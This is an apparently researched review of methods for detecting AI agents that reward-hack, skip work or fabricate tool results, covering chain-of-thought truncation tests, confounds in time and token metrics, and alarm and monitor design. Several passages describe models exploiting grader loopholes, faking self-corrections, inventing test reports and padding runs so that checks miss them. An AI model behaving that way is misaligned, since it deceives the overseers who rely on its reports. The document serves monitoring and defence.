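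Comparing a model with its earlier self can also mistake learning for cheating, because a model that learns to solve problems properly may need less reasoning and settle earlier. This didn't happen in Wang, Joshi and colleagues' experiments, where the scores of honestly trained models stayed flat or fell. The test would miss cases if the model was already exploiting the hint before training, because the threshold would be too high. Wang, Joshi and colleagues suggest setting the threshold on a small set of problems known to have no loophole.

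### Shortcuts that the tests miss

The tests work by truncating a chain of thought, so they can't measure a model that doesn't write one. Wang, Joshi and colleagues had to leave their smallest model out of one code experiment because it had learned to exploit the grader without writing any reasoning. A missing chain of thought is easy to notice, though, unless the provider hides the reasoning.

A model that takes a shortcut can also settle on its answer late. In Shen, Wang and colleagues' test, the model answered four of the hinted problems incorrectly, and those answers mostly looked like ordinary uncertain reasoning. If a hint takes several steps of calculation to use, it may not help the model until partway through its chain of reasoning.

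Visible changes of mind don't show that the reasoning is honest. Wang, Joshi and colleagues found that a cheating model often appeared to correct itself when its calculation disagreed with the hint, as in the carrot puzzle. These corrections looked like careful checking but moved the answer towards the hint. Shen, Wang and colleagues expected forced answers in honest reasoning to sometimes move away from the final answer, but a measure of these reversals distinguished honest from hinted reasoning with an AUROC of only 0.520. Boppana and colleagues found that reconsiderations and sudden realisations were about twice as common when the probe was less confident, so these phrases often reflect real uncertainty, but they aren't reliable enough to show that a particular answer was reached honestly.

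Wang, Joshi and colleagues expect that penalising high TRACE scores during training would teach models to cheat in a way that shows up only at the end of the chain of thought, though they haven't tested this. Zhang and colleagues used ConfLens more cautiously, attaching a written warning to suspicious answers before a reward model (a model that scores answers for training) judged them. The accepted answers then included more honest reasoning, but the researchers didn't train a model on those scores, so they couldn't tell whether it would learn to avoid the warning.

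### Access to the model

All of these methods require someone to cut the model's chain of thought and make the model continue from the shortened version. This is easy with an open-weight model on one's own hardware. Customers of a hosted model often can't do it, particularly if the provider hides the chain of thought. Beyond that, the methods need different things:

| Method | What it needs besides the chain of thought |
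|---|---|
| TRACE | Several forced answers at each cut, a grader, and scores from the model before training |
| Self-commitment latency | Several forced answers at each cut, and a way to compare them with the final answer |
| ConfLens with DACS | The probabilities of the first answer token after each step |
| Boppana and colleagues' probes | The model's internal state, and examples to train the probe |

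The developer of a model has all of this, so the methods are more practical for checking a model during training than for checking a service bought from someone else. They also add work, since forcing five answers after every 30 tokens means about 50 answers for a chain of 300 tokens and 2,500 for a chain of 15,000. Shen, Wang and colleagues see their method as a tool for audits, not continuous monitoring, and suggest checking a few early points first.

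### From single answers to agent runs

The detection experiments used single maths and code questions, mostly with small models and loopholes that the researchers had planted. Wang, Joshi and colleagues expect real loopholes to be subtler. Zhang and colleagues restrict their claims to tasks with checkable answers. They also exclude cheating in which the model interferes with its environment, which leaves out many of the ways agents exploit tests.

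Datta and colleagues came closest to agent work by testing tool choices and search queries, but they tested only single decisions and didn't run the searches. Their results also suggest the method would work poorly for tool choices, because models nearly always choose the tool before they start reasoning.

A whole run is harder to interrupt than a chain of thought. If a coding agent has edited files and run tests, the tester has to restore the files to their state at each cut-off point, make the agent finish immediately, and grade the result. For complex tasks, Wang, Joshi and colleagues suggest, but haven't tested, asking the model to wrap up its reasoning instead of demanding an instant answer. A model that can finish quickly has probably done little of the problem-solving in its visible reasoning.

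An early-answer test might detect some fabricated tool results. An honest agent can't know a customer's bank balance before looking it up. If an agent forced to answer before the lookup gives the exact balance it later reports, and the balance wasn't in the prompt, the agent probably didn't get it from the tool. But this method would be of little use for checking a claim such as "all tests pass", which an honest agent may also expect to be true before running the tests. Even for the bank balance, comparing the agent's report with the tool's output would be simpler.

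## Other causes of changes in time and token counts

An operator who can't interrupt a model's reasoning can still log each run's duration and token count, but both can change a lot while the agent works as honestly and carefully as before. A busy server can more than double the time an answer takes, and a different harness can multiply the input tokens for the same task by 20.

### Server load and batching

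The same answer takes longer on a busy server mainly because of batching. At each step, the server loads the model's weights once and uses them to generate the next token for many requests together. This raises total output, but each step takes longer because the chip also has to read the stored history of every request in the batch. New requests may also have to wait for a place in the batch.

Barazandeh, Lundell and Lugo-Martinez (2026), in *Late but Valuable*, measured the effect with Qwen3-8B on a single GPU. They sent either 8 or 56 requests at the same time and timed answers that the model gave after reasoning.

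| Average per answer | 8 requests | 56 requests |
|---|---|---|
| Wait before the first token | 2.1 seconds | 10.0 seconds |
| Time spent writing | 37.3 seconds | 77.4 seconds |
| Tokens written | 1,359 | 1,430 |
| Writing speed (tokens per second) | 35.8 | 17.4 |

When the requests all arrived at once, the answers took 2.2 times as long, though they were about the same length. Very short answers slowed down even more. When the model answered in seven tokens without reasoning, the average time rose from 2.6 to 14.2 seconds, nearly all of it waiting. In ordinary use, requests don't all arrive at once, so the effect will often be smaller.

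Load also varies by time of day and day of the week. If an operator sets a baseline from runs during office hours, a run at night may look suspiciously fast. *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance* (2026) points out that providers may respond to high demand by shortening prompts or switching to a compressed version of the model, which could make answers worse. Slow runs and wrong answers could then become more common at the same hours, even if the agent takes no more shortcuts than usual.

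Companies that host the same open-weight model can run it at very different speeds. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, analysed logs from their company's own service, AI Ping, for the last three months of 2025. For DeepSeek-V3.2, choosing among providers raised the average writing speed by about 90% compared with using the official service directly, so an answer took 53% of the original time to write. Dedicated servers cost more than shared ones, but their response times varied less in July 2025 tests reported in *What Limits Agentic Systems Efficiency?* (2025).

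Some of the delay may come from the operator's own software. In another experiment by Barazandeh and colleagues, Claude Haiku 5.5 typically answered in 0.88 seconds without reasoning, but the client program left a median gap of 4.6 seconds between requests. A timer that started when the data arrived, rather than when the program sent the request, would mostly have measured that gap.

### Caches, guesses and retries

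When a prompt begins with exactly the same text as a recent one, the provider can reuse its earlier processing of that text, which is called caching. *Don't Break the Cache* (2026) tested caching on agent tasks with four models. It cut the cost by 41 to 80% but shortened the wait for the first token by only 6 to 31%. Total time changes by an even smaller percentage, since most of it is spent generating the output.

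Caches also expire. In *Token Reduction Is Not Cost Reduction*, Weinberger and Hozez (2026) ran Claude Code with a provider cache that lasted five minutes. Reading a cached token cost 0.1 times the normal input price, and storing a new one cost 1.25 times. At those prices, if an agent with a history of 50,000 tokens waits six minutes for a test suite, its next call has to store the history again, which costs as much as 62,500 ordinary input tokens. After a four-minute wait, rereading the history from the cache would cost as much as 5,000.

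With speculative decoding, writing speed depends on the text itself. A small, fast model guesses the next few tokens, and the large model checks all of them in one pass, which takes about as long as writing a single token. The server keeps the guesses up to the first one that fails the check, then adds one token from the large model. If each guess passes with probability a, independently of the others, and the small model makes four guesses at a time, the average number of tokens per pass is

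1 + a + a² + a³ + a⁴

This is 3.4 when a is 0.8 and 1.9 when a is 0.5. In its exact form, the method doesn't change how likely the large model is to write any given text, but it produces predictable text faster than unusual text. A standard test report would therefore appear quickly whether or not the agent had run the tests.

Retries lengthen a run without any extra work by the agent. When a request fails, client software often waits and tries again, doubling the wait each time. Three failures with waits of 1, 2 and 4 seconds add at least 7 seconds, and the trace may show only one slow call. Some systems send a backup request from the start, which raises the cost rather than the time. Barazandeh and colleagues tested a rule of requesting one answer with reasoning and one without, and using the reasoned one if it arrives in time. This cost 1.78 times as much as requesting the reasoned answer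 alone.

An agent that makes tool calls in parallel can finish sooner without skipping any work. A reader can distinguish three parallel searches from a single one only if the trace records the start and end time of every call.

### Tokens that a customer can't count

Each model family has its own tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. A file of 12,000 characters is 3,000 tokens at four characters per token and 4,000 at three. Switching models could therefore raise token counts by a third even if the agent read and wrote the same text. Counting characters avoids this problem if the operator has the text.

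When a provider hides the reasoning, the operator usually sees at most a summary, as *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (2025) notes. *Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills* (2025) warns of a potential risk that providers could raise the bill by overstating the number of hidden tokens or padding the reasoning with irrelevant text. Customers can do little to check for this.

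Even an accurate token count can mislead, because the same field in the usage record can include different things for different models. Weinberger and Hozez compared token counts with actual bills. The output count seemed to include hidden reasoning for Claude Sonnet 5 but not for Claude Haiku 4.5. As they raised Haiku's effort setting, its recorded output stayed at about 780 tokens per run, but the unexplained share of the bill grew from 11.0% to 18.3%, equivalent to between 753 and 1,283 tokens per run at the output price. If their inference is right, a Haiku run could contain far more or far less reasoning than usual with no change in its output count.

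### Shortening the history

Agents reread their history at every call, so many harnesses delete or summarise old parts of it, or compress tool outputs before the model reads them. Weinberger and Hozez tested Claude Code on 103 coding tasks, alone and with each of three programs meant to reduce how much the model reads. The most aggressive program removed 38.4% of the tokens in tool outputs, but the bill rose by 6.8% (95% confidence interval 2.8 to 11.3%). The success rate with it was 97.5%, compared with 96.2% for Claude Code alone.

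Weinberger and Hozez estimate that tool outputs made up only 3.3% of the cost, so removing 38.4% of them would save about 1.3%. About three-quarters of the cost came from the harness's standing instructions and tool descriptions, which the program couldn't change. With compression, the average run also grew from 4.46 to 4.69 turns. Weinberger and Hozez found additional searching, diagnosis and testing in these runs. This is consistent with the model looking for information that the compression had removed, but they don't claim to have proved it. Across tasks, the amount of compression barely predicted the change in cost.

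A second program, Headroom, raised the cost by 48.4%, although the agents took slightly fewer turns and succeeded about as often as without it. The researchers couldn't inspect its inner workings and don't explain the increase. Someone watching only the cost would have thought the agents were struggling.

Deleting old text also invalidates the cache for everything after the deletion, so the provider has to process and bill those tokens again. *The Hidden Costs of Forgetting* (2026) found that when parts of two coding agents' histories were deleted, these re-billed tokens contributed to every increase in estimated cost. Deleting tool outputs also led to extra turns.

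Limiting the length of each prompt doesn't limit the total token count. With at most 15,000 tokens per prompt, ten calls can use 150,000 prompt tokens and twenty calls can use 300,000. *Beyond Token Savings* (2026) notes that the model calls that write summaries also use tokens, so a complete count has to include them.

A 6.8% increase cannot be detected in a single run because runs vary too much. *An Empirical Cost Attribution of Context-Compression Gateways in Multi-Turn Coding Agents* (2026) reports between 7 and 18 turns for the same task with the same settings. The increase can still shift the average over thousands of runs.

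### The harness and the model

Alier Forment, Casañ Guerrero and colleagues (2026), in *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface*, gave seven harnesses the same task. The agent had to find an issue in an online code repository, create a branch, apply a supplied patch, commit it, open a pull request and report how many files a folder contained. The researchers inspected the repository afterwards instead of relying on the agent's report. The table gives medians for completed runs, which used a mixture of five models.

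| Harness | Completed runs | Input tokens | Output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| pi | 4 of 4 | 14,660 | 824 |
| Tau | 4 of 4 | 16,459 | 1,064 |
| Hermes | 7 of 8 | 75,352 | 991 |
| Codex | 6 of 8 | 92,639 | 1,226 |
| opencode | 7 of 8 | 131,649 | 1,186 |
| Claude Code | 5 of 6 | 260,170 | 1,197 |
| qwen-code | 7 of 8 | 288,808 | 1,367 |

Input varies by a factor of 20 across the agents, while output varies by only 1.7, because they carried very different amounts of text from call to call. Claude Code, for example, sends descriptions of 27 built-in tools with every request, so its first request contains about 22,000 tokens before any work has begun, more than the agent pi used for the whole task.

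The median failed run used 181,806 input tokens and the median completed run 81,510. (Another part of the paper gives 170,937 and 83,600.) Differences between harnesses, rather than failure itself, could explain much of this gap. Only six of the 46 runs failed, and none of those used pi or Tau, the two harnesses that used the fewest tokens, so these harnesses lower only the median for completed runs. The median failed run used fewer tokens than a typical completed run with Claude Code or qwen-code.

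One of the failures shows why token counts have to be compared within the same harness. A 27-billion-parameter model running in Claude Code found the issue but abandoned the task after reading 94,572 tokens. The same model needed 188,183 tokens to finish the task in Claude Code with some additional tools, but only 17,416 to finish it with Tau. The abandoned run's count was therefore about half that of the completed Claude Code run, but more than five times that of the completed Tau run.

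A new model can also change token use. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (Agarwal, Lvova and colleagues, 2026) compared the token use of 404 engineers at the software company JetBrains with their code changes (commits) over five weeks. A new model arrived during the study, and in the weeks when engineers worked with it, they used about 45% more tokens for the same number of commits. The study doesn't isolate the cause. The model may use more tokens for the same work, or engineers may have given it harder work.

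Token use was only loosely related to output. A week with twice an engineer's usual number of commits used only about 20% more tokens. Among weeks with similar numbers of commits, the 90th percentile of token use was 39 to 240 times the 10th. Some tokens went into research and planning, which may never produce a commit. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that token spend measures how much people use agents, not what they achieve. They also cite the 6.8% increase in cost after compression and attribute it to extra turns more firmly than Weinberger and Hozez do.

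### When the number becomes a target

Some companies have rewarded engineers for using many tokens. Agarwal and colleagues mention a dashboard at Meta on which employees competed to be the top user, and minimum monthly spending targets at Salesforce. After reports that staff inflated their usage, Meta told engineers that token counts would not affect their evaluations, and Amazon shut down a leaderboard of its own. Agarwal and colleagues regard these reports as anecdotal, but rewarding token use gives engineers a reason to inflate it, so a high count may reflect only that incentive.

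Training that penalizes token use can reward an agent for skipping tests. Suppose a coding agent earns 1 point for an accepted repair and loses 0.01 points per 1,000 tokens. If running the tests takes 5,000 tokens, the agent loses 0.05 points, so testing raises its expected score only if it raises the chance of an accepted repair by more than 5 percentage points. On easy bugs, where the first repair is right 97% of the time, testing can raise that chance by at most 3 percentage points, so the agent scores higher by skipping the tests. If the grader also expects a test report, inventing one takes fewer tokens than running the tests.

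Training that rewards brevity shortens honest runs too, because the agent stops repeating searches and rechecking answers that were already right. *ShorterBetter*, for example, trains reasoning models towards the length of the shortest correct answer among several attempts. If such a model's runs were compared with those from before the training, it would appear to be skipping work, even if it had only become more concise.

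Time limits can also favour short answers over useful ones. Barazandeh and colleagues had Claude Haiku 5.5 decide whether to accept or reject simulated laboratory samples. Accepting a good sample earned 1 point, accepting a bad one lost 1 point, and rejecting earned nothing. With reasoning allowed, 45% of 1,200 answers arrived within 2.1 seconds, and 96% of those contained no reasoning tokens. The answers that arrived within that time were worth 0.05 points on average, while the later ones were worth 0.25, so a system that discarded the later answers would have lost most of the value. This doesn't show that reasoning caused the difference, because the samples that took longer may have had more points to gain.

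More reasoning doesn't always improve decisions, though. In a separate test of Haiku's decisions, raising the effort setting from low to high increased the 99th percentile of response time from 8.6 to 14.2 seconds and the cost by about a third, but didn't detectably improve the decisions.

If training penalises an agent for unusually short runs, the agent can pad them by rereading files, repeating its reasoning or pausing, which is easier than doing the work it skipped. Padding can raise total time and token counts to any level, but if the agent skipped a test run, the harness's log still won't contain one.

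### Comparisons that remain useful

The fairest comparison for a run is with recent runs of the same type of task that used the same model version, harness, provider, effort setting and history compression. After a change to any of these, the operator needs new runs for comparison.

Time is most useful when the trace separates waiting, writing and tool time. In the server-load experiment, total time more than doubled, but the number of tokens rose by only 5% while the writing speed halved, so longer reasoning was not the main cause. Output tokens are therefore a better measure than seconds of how much the model wrote, as long as the count includes hidden reasoning. Tool time needs to be compared separately, with earlier calls to the same tool, because a slow database has nothing to do with how busy the model's server is.

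Token counts are also more informative when split by source. In *Agent ATO*, Kawamoto, Higo and Kula (2026) describe a program they built that charts the tokens a model writes and the tokens in its tool results separately for each step. They ran one coding agent ten times on the same bug and examined two runs with high token use. The model had reconsidered competing repairs at great length in one run and had read large files in the other.

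Two runs compared on another bug followed a similar repair strategy, but one agent tested its changes repeatedly while the other edited several times and never ran a test. The difference was visible in the order of the actions, so there was no need to judge whether either run was unusually long or short.

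## Setting alarms on running agents

An operator with thousands of runs a week can't read every trace, so a program has to choose which ones a person should see. Because fabricated results are usually rare, even a fairly good detector will raise more false alarms than true ones. In tests, checks for specific missing evidence have done better than alarms based on time, token counts or confidence.

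### What a standard trace contains

OpenTelemetry, an open standard for recording what software does, now includes conventions for AI agents. It records each operation as a span with a name, a start time and an end time. Its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* has separate operations for running an agent, calling a model and executing a tool, so a trace can show that a lookup ran, not just that the model generated a call for one.

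The conventions recommend recording input tokens, output tokens, and tokens read from and written to the provider's cache for a call to an agent. They also recommend recording why the model stopped, which distinguishes a finished answer from one that hit a length limit. Recording the text of the messages is optional. A trace with only the recommended data is therefore enough to set alarms on time and tokens, but not to compare an answer with what the tools returned. Operators may hesitate to record the text because it can contain private data. The team writing for the CNCF removes sensitive data from tool outputs before logging them.

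OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI are still changing. Version 1.37 renamed the field for the provider, version 1.40 added cached tokens and version 1.41 added reasoning tokens, according to a list by the database company Greptime (2026). Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, reports that the project moved the conventions to a separate repository in June 2026 and had made no official release there by 21 August. Existing logging tools are supposed to keep using the older version by default, so two agents in one company may record the same thing under different names. An alarm that reads a renamed field could stop working without anyone noticing.

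### Alarms for expensive runs

The CNCF team described its alarms in August 2026. After each run, a program checks the duration, cost, number of tool calls, loops and token efficiency, and people review the runs it flags. The team also recommends an alert when a run costs more than some multiple of the agent's rolling average. Because a loop can use up a budget within seconds, the team also sets hard limits on the number of iterations and on calls to each tool, and blocks identical consecutive calls.

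These alarms mostly catch runs that use unusually large amounts of resources, which suits the team's main concern about loops and histories that grow out of control. But if an agent costs $0.40 per run on average and the alert is set at three times that, or $1.20, a run in which the agent skips every lookup and invents the answer might cost $0.05 and never trigger the alert. Flags for duration and tool count could catch unusually low values as well as high ones, but the team's examples of flagged runs are loops, high costs and tool errors.

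Amazon Web Services' *AGENTOPS05-BP02 Monitor agent behavior patterns and detect anomalies* comes closer to covering both unusually low and unusually high values. It recommends collecting two to four weeks of data for each agent, including how many rounds of reasoning it needs, which tools it uses and how confident it is. The operator then sets a band around the normal values, with a lower limit as well as an upper one.

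AWS also recommends updating the baseline weekly for agents that are still changing and monthly or less often for stable ones, because alarms based on a fixed baseline will eventually flag normal behaviour. However, updating can hide a gradual decline. If an agent makes slightly fewer lookups every week, each new baseline will be lower too. Keeping an old baseline for comparison would reveal the decline.

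### An alarm for both tails

To build an alarm that also catches unusually small runs, an operator can start by grouping runs with the same type of task, model version, harness and settings. Suppose one group has a median of 200,000 tokens, and the natural logarithms of the token counts follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.7. (These numbers are invented.)

Logarithms help because token counts are skewed. Some runs use several times the median, but none can use less than zero. A common rule flags any run more than two standard deviations from the average. In this group, the average is about 255,000 tokens and the standard deviation about 203,000, so the lower limit would be −151,000 and the rule could never flag a run for using too few tokens. The same rule applied to the logarithms gives limits of 49,000 and 811,000 tokens.

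The operator can then choose the limits by deciding how many false alarms are acceptable. Limits at the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles, which are 51,000 and 789,000 tokens, flag 5% of good runs, half in each tail. An operator who cares mainly about skipped work could use the whole 5% for the lower tail, which raises the lower limit to 63,000 tokens. With hundreds of past runs, the operator can read the percentiles from a sorted list, and taking logarithms makes no difference because it doesn't change the order. Taking logarithms does matter in small groups, where the operator has to estimate the curve because there are so few runs in the tails. In a group of 20, only one run would be expected to fall below the 5th percentile.

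The alarm catches more bad runs when good runs vary less. If agents that skip work use half the normal number of tokens, with the same spread, only 26% of their runs fall below the 63,000-token threshold. If the operator could group runs more narrowly, with a standard deviation of 0.35, the 5th percentile would be 112,000 tokens, and an alarm set there would catch 63% of those runs with no more false alarms.

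Some bad runs will still have normal token counts, so the alarm should also go off when the trace lacks a tool call that the answer implies, a check that needs no baseline. If the agent reports that the tests pass, the trace should contain a test command run after the last edit. If it reports a bank balance, the trace should contain a successful lookup of that account.

A flag is only a reason to check the run's outcome, for example by running the tests again or reading the order from the database. Each additional alarm adds false alarms. Four independent alarms that each flag 5% of good runs would together flag 19% of them. To keep the total at 5%, each could flag only about 1.3%.

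### When fabrication is rare

Suppose an agent makes 10,000 runs and fabricates a result in 2% of them. A detector has a recall of 60% and a false-alarm rate of 5%.

| | Fabricated runs | Good runs | All runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 120 | 490 | 610 |
| Not flagged | 80 | 9,310 | 9,390 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

The precision is 120 ÷ 610, or about 20%, so four out of five alarms are false. In general,

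precision = (recall × share of bad runs) ÷ (recall × share of bad runs + false-alarm rate × share of good runs)

Because good runs far outnumber bad ones, reducing false alarms raises precision more than finding more bad runs does. A recall of 100% would raise precision only to 29%, but a false-alarm rate of 1% would raise it to 55%.

The detector would still save reviewers a lot of work. A random selection of 610 runs would contain about 12 fabricated ones, a tenth as many as the detector's 610. If each review takes ten minutes, a reviewer would spend 51 minutes per fabrication found with the detector and more than eight hours with random selection. If an automatic check of the outcome then caught 90% of the fabricated runs among the 610 and wrongly rejected 1% of the good ones, a person would have to review only about 113 runs, 108 of them fabricated.

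The fabrications that the detector misses are much harder to count. The 80 missed cases are less than 1% of the unflagged runs, so a random check of 200 unflagged runs would find about two. An operator can get an answer sooner by making a tool fail in a known way, as Kaynar and colleagues did, and counting how many of the resulting fabrications the detector flags. This measures recall only for the kinds of fault the operator thought to plant.

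### A monitor that follows each step

Total execution time and token counts are known only when a run ends. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (Dubey, 2026) tested monitors that raise an alarm while the agent is still working. The study used 2,823 runs, most with small versions of Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 and some with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

After each step, the basic monitor receives 43 numbers. Of these, 32 encode the text of the step and four summarise how improbable the model's tokens were. The other seven cover the type of action, the length of the output, any error, and the logarithm of the time taken. The monitor learns from healthy runs only. It predicts the numbers for the next step, measures how far the actual ones differ, and adds this surprise to a running total:

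new total = the larger of 0 and (old total + surprise − allowance)

If the allowance is 0.5 and every step has a surprise of 0.9, the total grows by 0.4 per step and passes a threshold of 2 at the sixth step, though no single step looked unusual. Statisticians call this method CUSUM, for cumulative sum.

Dubey sets the threshold so that the highest total in a run exceeds it in only 5% of healthy runs. If each step instead had an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, 64% of healthy 20-step runs would have at least one.

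The table shows how often the main monitor detected planted faults. The ranges cover up to nine sets of runs with different agents and tasks.

| Planted fault | Runs with the fault that the monitor flagged |
|---|---|
| The agent repeats itself in a loop | 48–100% |
| One tool error leads to others | 17–100% |
| The agent moves away from its goal | 66–86% in four of five sets |
| A tool returns malformed data | 5–50% |
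| A search returns the wrong document | 0–20% |

The monitor is best at detecting faults that change the agent's behaviour and worst at detecting calls that look normal but return bad data, which are a common source of fabrication.

On runs from two other projects, the AUROC was a poor guide to the alarm's performance. On one set of 1,882 runs, the monitor had an AUROC of 0.745 but detected only 4.8% of the failures at the 5% setting, no more than flagging 5% of runs at random would find. On the other set, the AUROC was 0.779 and the detection rate was 31.1%. AUROC averages over all possible cut-offs, while an alarm uses only one, at the strict end, so the same caution applies to any signal known only by its AUROC. In the first set, 61% of the failed runs also ended within three steps of the fault, which left little time for the running total to grow.

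Dubey also tested whether the monitor needs token probabilities. Removing them from four sets of runs changed the AUROC by 0.000 and the detection rate by 0.002, so the monitor works almost as well when a provider withholds them. The released version leaves out execution time because it varies between machines. Dubey doesn't report how removing only time or only output length affects detection, so it is unclear how much either contributes. Adding nine measures of content, such as how well a search result matches the query, raised the detection rate from 27% to 58% for corrupted data and from 74% to 79% for faults in behaviour.

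The thresholds don't carry over to other models. Dubey's monitor, fitted on Qwen runs, had an AUROC of 0.527 on Llama runs and flagged 75% of the healthy ones. Refitting it on Llama's own runs raised the AUROC to 0.885.

The evidence on fabrication is limited and not encouraging. Of 30 runs without planted faults, 11 failed, and three of those contained an invented count. The monitor caught one of the three. It also flagged 36% of healthy runs, even when its baseline came from runs at the same sampling temperature (which controls how random the model's choices are). Another seven runs ended without an answer, and a simple check for an empty or unfinished last step found all seven.

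Dubey then wrote fixed checks that need no training. One recalculates the total in the agent's answer from the tool results it received, and another checks whether the agent made every tool call the task requires. The table compares these checks with the monitor on the same runs.

| Method | Failures caught | Healthy runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor | 54% | 11 of 63 |
| Recalculated totals | 60% | 0 of 63 |
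| Recalculated totals and required calls | 96% | 0 of 63 |

Dubey wrote the checks after looking at failures in these runs, so a later test on 120 new runs is fairer. In that test, recalculating totals caught 54% of the failures, and also checking for required calls raised this to 93%. The checks flagged none of the 64 healthy runs, though with so few runs the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 4.6%. They also caught all 26 fabrications in a set of runs designed to provoke them. These results are strong, but the tasks had totals that a program could recalculate and a known list of required calls, which a request to summarise a debate or design a website does not have.

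### Comparison with random abstention

A monitor can look successful just by withholding many answers. Gurram tested one that withholds the answer at the second tool or formatting error, or if the answer contains a number that appears in no tool result. It also logs words of uncertainty but doesn't withhold answers because of them.

With GPT-4o-mini, the monitor abstained on 33.5% of 600 tasks, and the share of tasks with a wrong answer fell from 55.8% to 32.8%. But abstaining on a random third of the tasks would also have removed about a third of the wrong answers:

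55.8% × (1 − 0.335) = 37.1%

Choosing which answers to withhold therefore accounted for only about 4 of the 23 percentage points. For the three open-weight models, the monitor did no better than withholding answers at random. With Qwen2.5-7B, it lowered the share of wrong answers from 55.3% to 31.3%, while random withholding at the same rate would have lowered it to 24.7%.

These figures depend on a crude word-matching test of correctness. When Gurram regraded the GPT-4o-mini answers by checking the executed calls and reported values, even the small advantage disappeared. The monitor had abstained on 186 of the tasks that could be graded this way, and the agent without the monitor got 100 of them wrong. A random selection of 186 gradable tasks would have included about 130 wrong answers. Some of the difference could be chance, because the runs with and without the monitor were separate, but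 there is no evidence here that the monitor picks out wrong answers. Gurram had claimed in earlier versions of the paper that the monitor reduced hallucination for every model that called tools, but later withdrew that claim.

Two rules made the monitor abstain. Under the original grading, the answer would have been wrong in 85% of the abstentions for repeated errors but only 24% of those for an unsupported number, compared with 56% overall. The program had counted list numbering and parts of dates as unsupported facts. Dubey applied a similar rule only to amounts of money and allowed sums of the tool results, and it flagged none of 25 healthy runs. Tracing numbers to tool results seems sound, but it needs careful rules about which numbers to check.

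Even the error rule was useful mainly because the harness didn't give the model the parameters each tool expected. After Gurram added this information, malformed calls largely disappeared and the rule fired on only 2.7% of runs. The monitor also can't detect fabrication when the agent calls no tool, because there is no result to compare with the answer. It does run quickly, taking a median of 7 microseconds per run compared with 3.6 seconds for the model.

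The same comparison works for any alarm. If an alarm flags 610 runs, the operator can check whether they contain more fabrications than 610 runs chosen at random from the same group. Without that comparison, a monitor that rejects more answers will always seem to make an agent safer.

### Reading the content of the steps

Some faults leave every metric normal. *Agent System Operations* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that has to move a medical appointment but keep the old one until a new time is confirmed. The agent cancels the old appointment first and finds no free time for a new one. Every tool call succeeds, so only someone who reads the request and the order of the calls would see the mistake.

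In *TrajAD*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B, a language model small enough to use at intervals during a task, to read a run and detect whether it was faulty and where the fault began. To build the training data, they started with about 32,000 good runs and made a faulty copy of each by changing one step and having another model write the rest. The faults included wrong reasoning or actions, unnecessary steps, and continuing when a task was impossible or already finished.

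| Model | Precision | Recall | Fault located and described correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B before training | 79.1% | 69.0% | 5.5% |
| Qwen3-4B after training (TrajAD) | 82.9% | 82.5% | 53.8% |

Training helped most with finding the faulty step, which an agent needs to know to go back and try again. The precision is far higher than the 20% in the earlier example because half of the test runs were faulty. The published figures imply a false-alarm rate of about 17%. If TrajAD did equally well on the 10,000 runs with 2% fabrication, it would raise 165 true alarms and about 1,670 false ones, a precision of 9%.

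Real runs could also be harder for TrajAD than the test. In each faulty run, a second model wrote everything after the fault, so TrajAD may partly have learned to recognise a change of writing style. It also treats unnecessary steps as a fault, so it might flag an honest agent that checks its work twice.

A general-purpose judge has similar difficulty with rare faults. Dubey had Gemini 2.5 Flash judge runs from one of the sets, and it caught 54.8% of the failures and flagged 5.2% of the healthy runs, close to the detector in the worked example. It detected every run in which the agent had drifted from its goal but only 18% of those with corrupted data. The step-by-step monitor caught all the corrupted-data runs in the same set, so the two could complement each other. The monitor adds less than a millisecond per step.

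### What to do with a flagged run

When most alarms are false, the response matters as much as the detector.

| Response | Cost | Harm if the alarm is false |
|---|---|---|
| Log the flag | Almost nothing | None |
| Run the task again | About as much as the first run | Wasted tokens, and possibly a second order or payment |
| Verify the outcome | A test run, a database query or a person's time | A delay |
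| Stop the run | Very little computation | Honest work stays unfinished |

Logging is the sensible way to start because it lets an operator measure the false-alarm rate before an alarm can interrupt anyone's work, but it prevents nothing until someone reads the log. AWS suggests sending unusual speed or error rates to an automated investigation, sending unusual behaviour to a person, and escalating security problems immediately. Under this scheme, an unusually short run with a missing tool call counts as unusual behaviour, so a person would review it.

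Stopping a run is the hardest response to justify when the detector is imprecise. In the worked example, stopping every flagged run would block 120 fabrications and 490 good results. That makes sense only if a fabrication does more than about four times as much harm as blocking a good result. A fabrication might do that much harm in a bank transfer, but probably not in a draft that someone will read anyway.

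An alarm can stop a run that exceeds an upper limit on time or tokens, but the harness can detect an unusually low total only after the run has finished. It can then hold back the answer until it has verified the outcome.

Retrying a task works better if the agent is told which check it failed. Dubey returned 55 failed runs to the last step at which the agent had gathered facts and let it continue from there. Retrying alone corrected 16% of them. Telling the agent which check had failed, without giving the right value, corrected 45%. This second method raised the success rate over all 120 runs from 52% to 73%, and no correct answer became wrong, because the checks had flagged no correct runs. A detector with more false alarms would put correct answers at risk. Retrying also doesn't help when the tool is broken, since the agent will get the same bad result.

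If an agent can change things in the world, checking its work only at the end may be too late. Wang, Pei and colleagues ran an agent three times on each of 32 tasks, such as updating orders, and planted a fault in three-quarters of the 96 runs. They counted a run as fully successful only if the result was correct and the agent had done nothing unsafe along the way, such as changing the wrong customer's order.

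| Response to faults | Correct result | No unsafe action | Both | Average tool steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.0% | 50.0% | 25.0% | 8.0 |
| Repair after the run | 99.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 16.1 |
| Interrupt during the run | 97.9% | 87.5% | 85.4% | 12.5 |

Repair after the run corrected nearly every result but could not undo unsafe actions. Interrupting the agent prevented most of those actions and took fewer steps. The detector, a language model that read the whole record, found all 72 faulty runs and flagged none of the 24 good ones, so the test shows the value of early alarms when none are false. The remaining failures happened when the agent did something irreversible before the next check. For payments, deletions and similar actions, the harness can require evidence before it executes the call, for example by confirming before a payment that the agent has looked up the right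 account.
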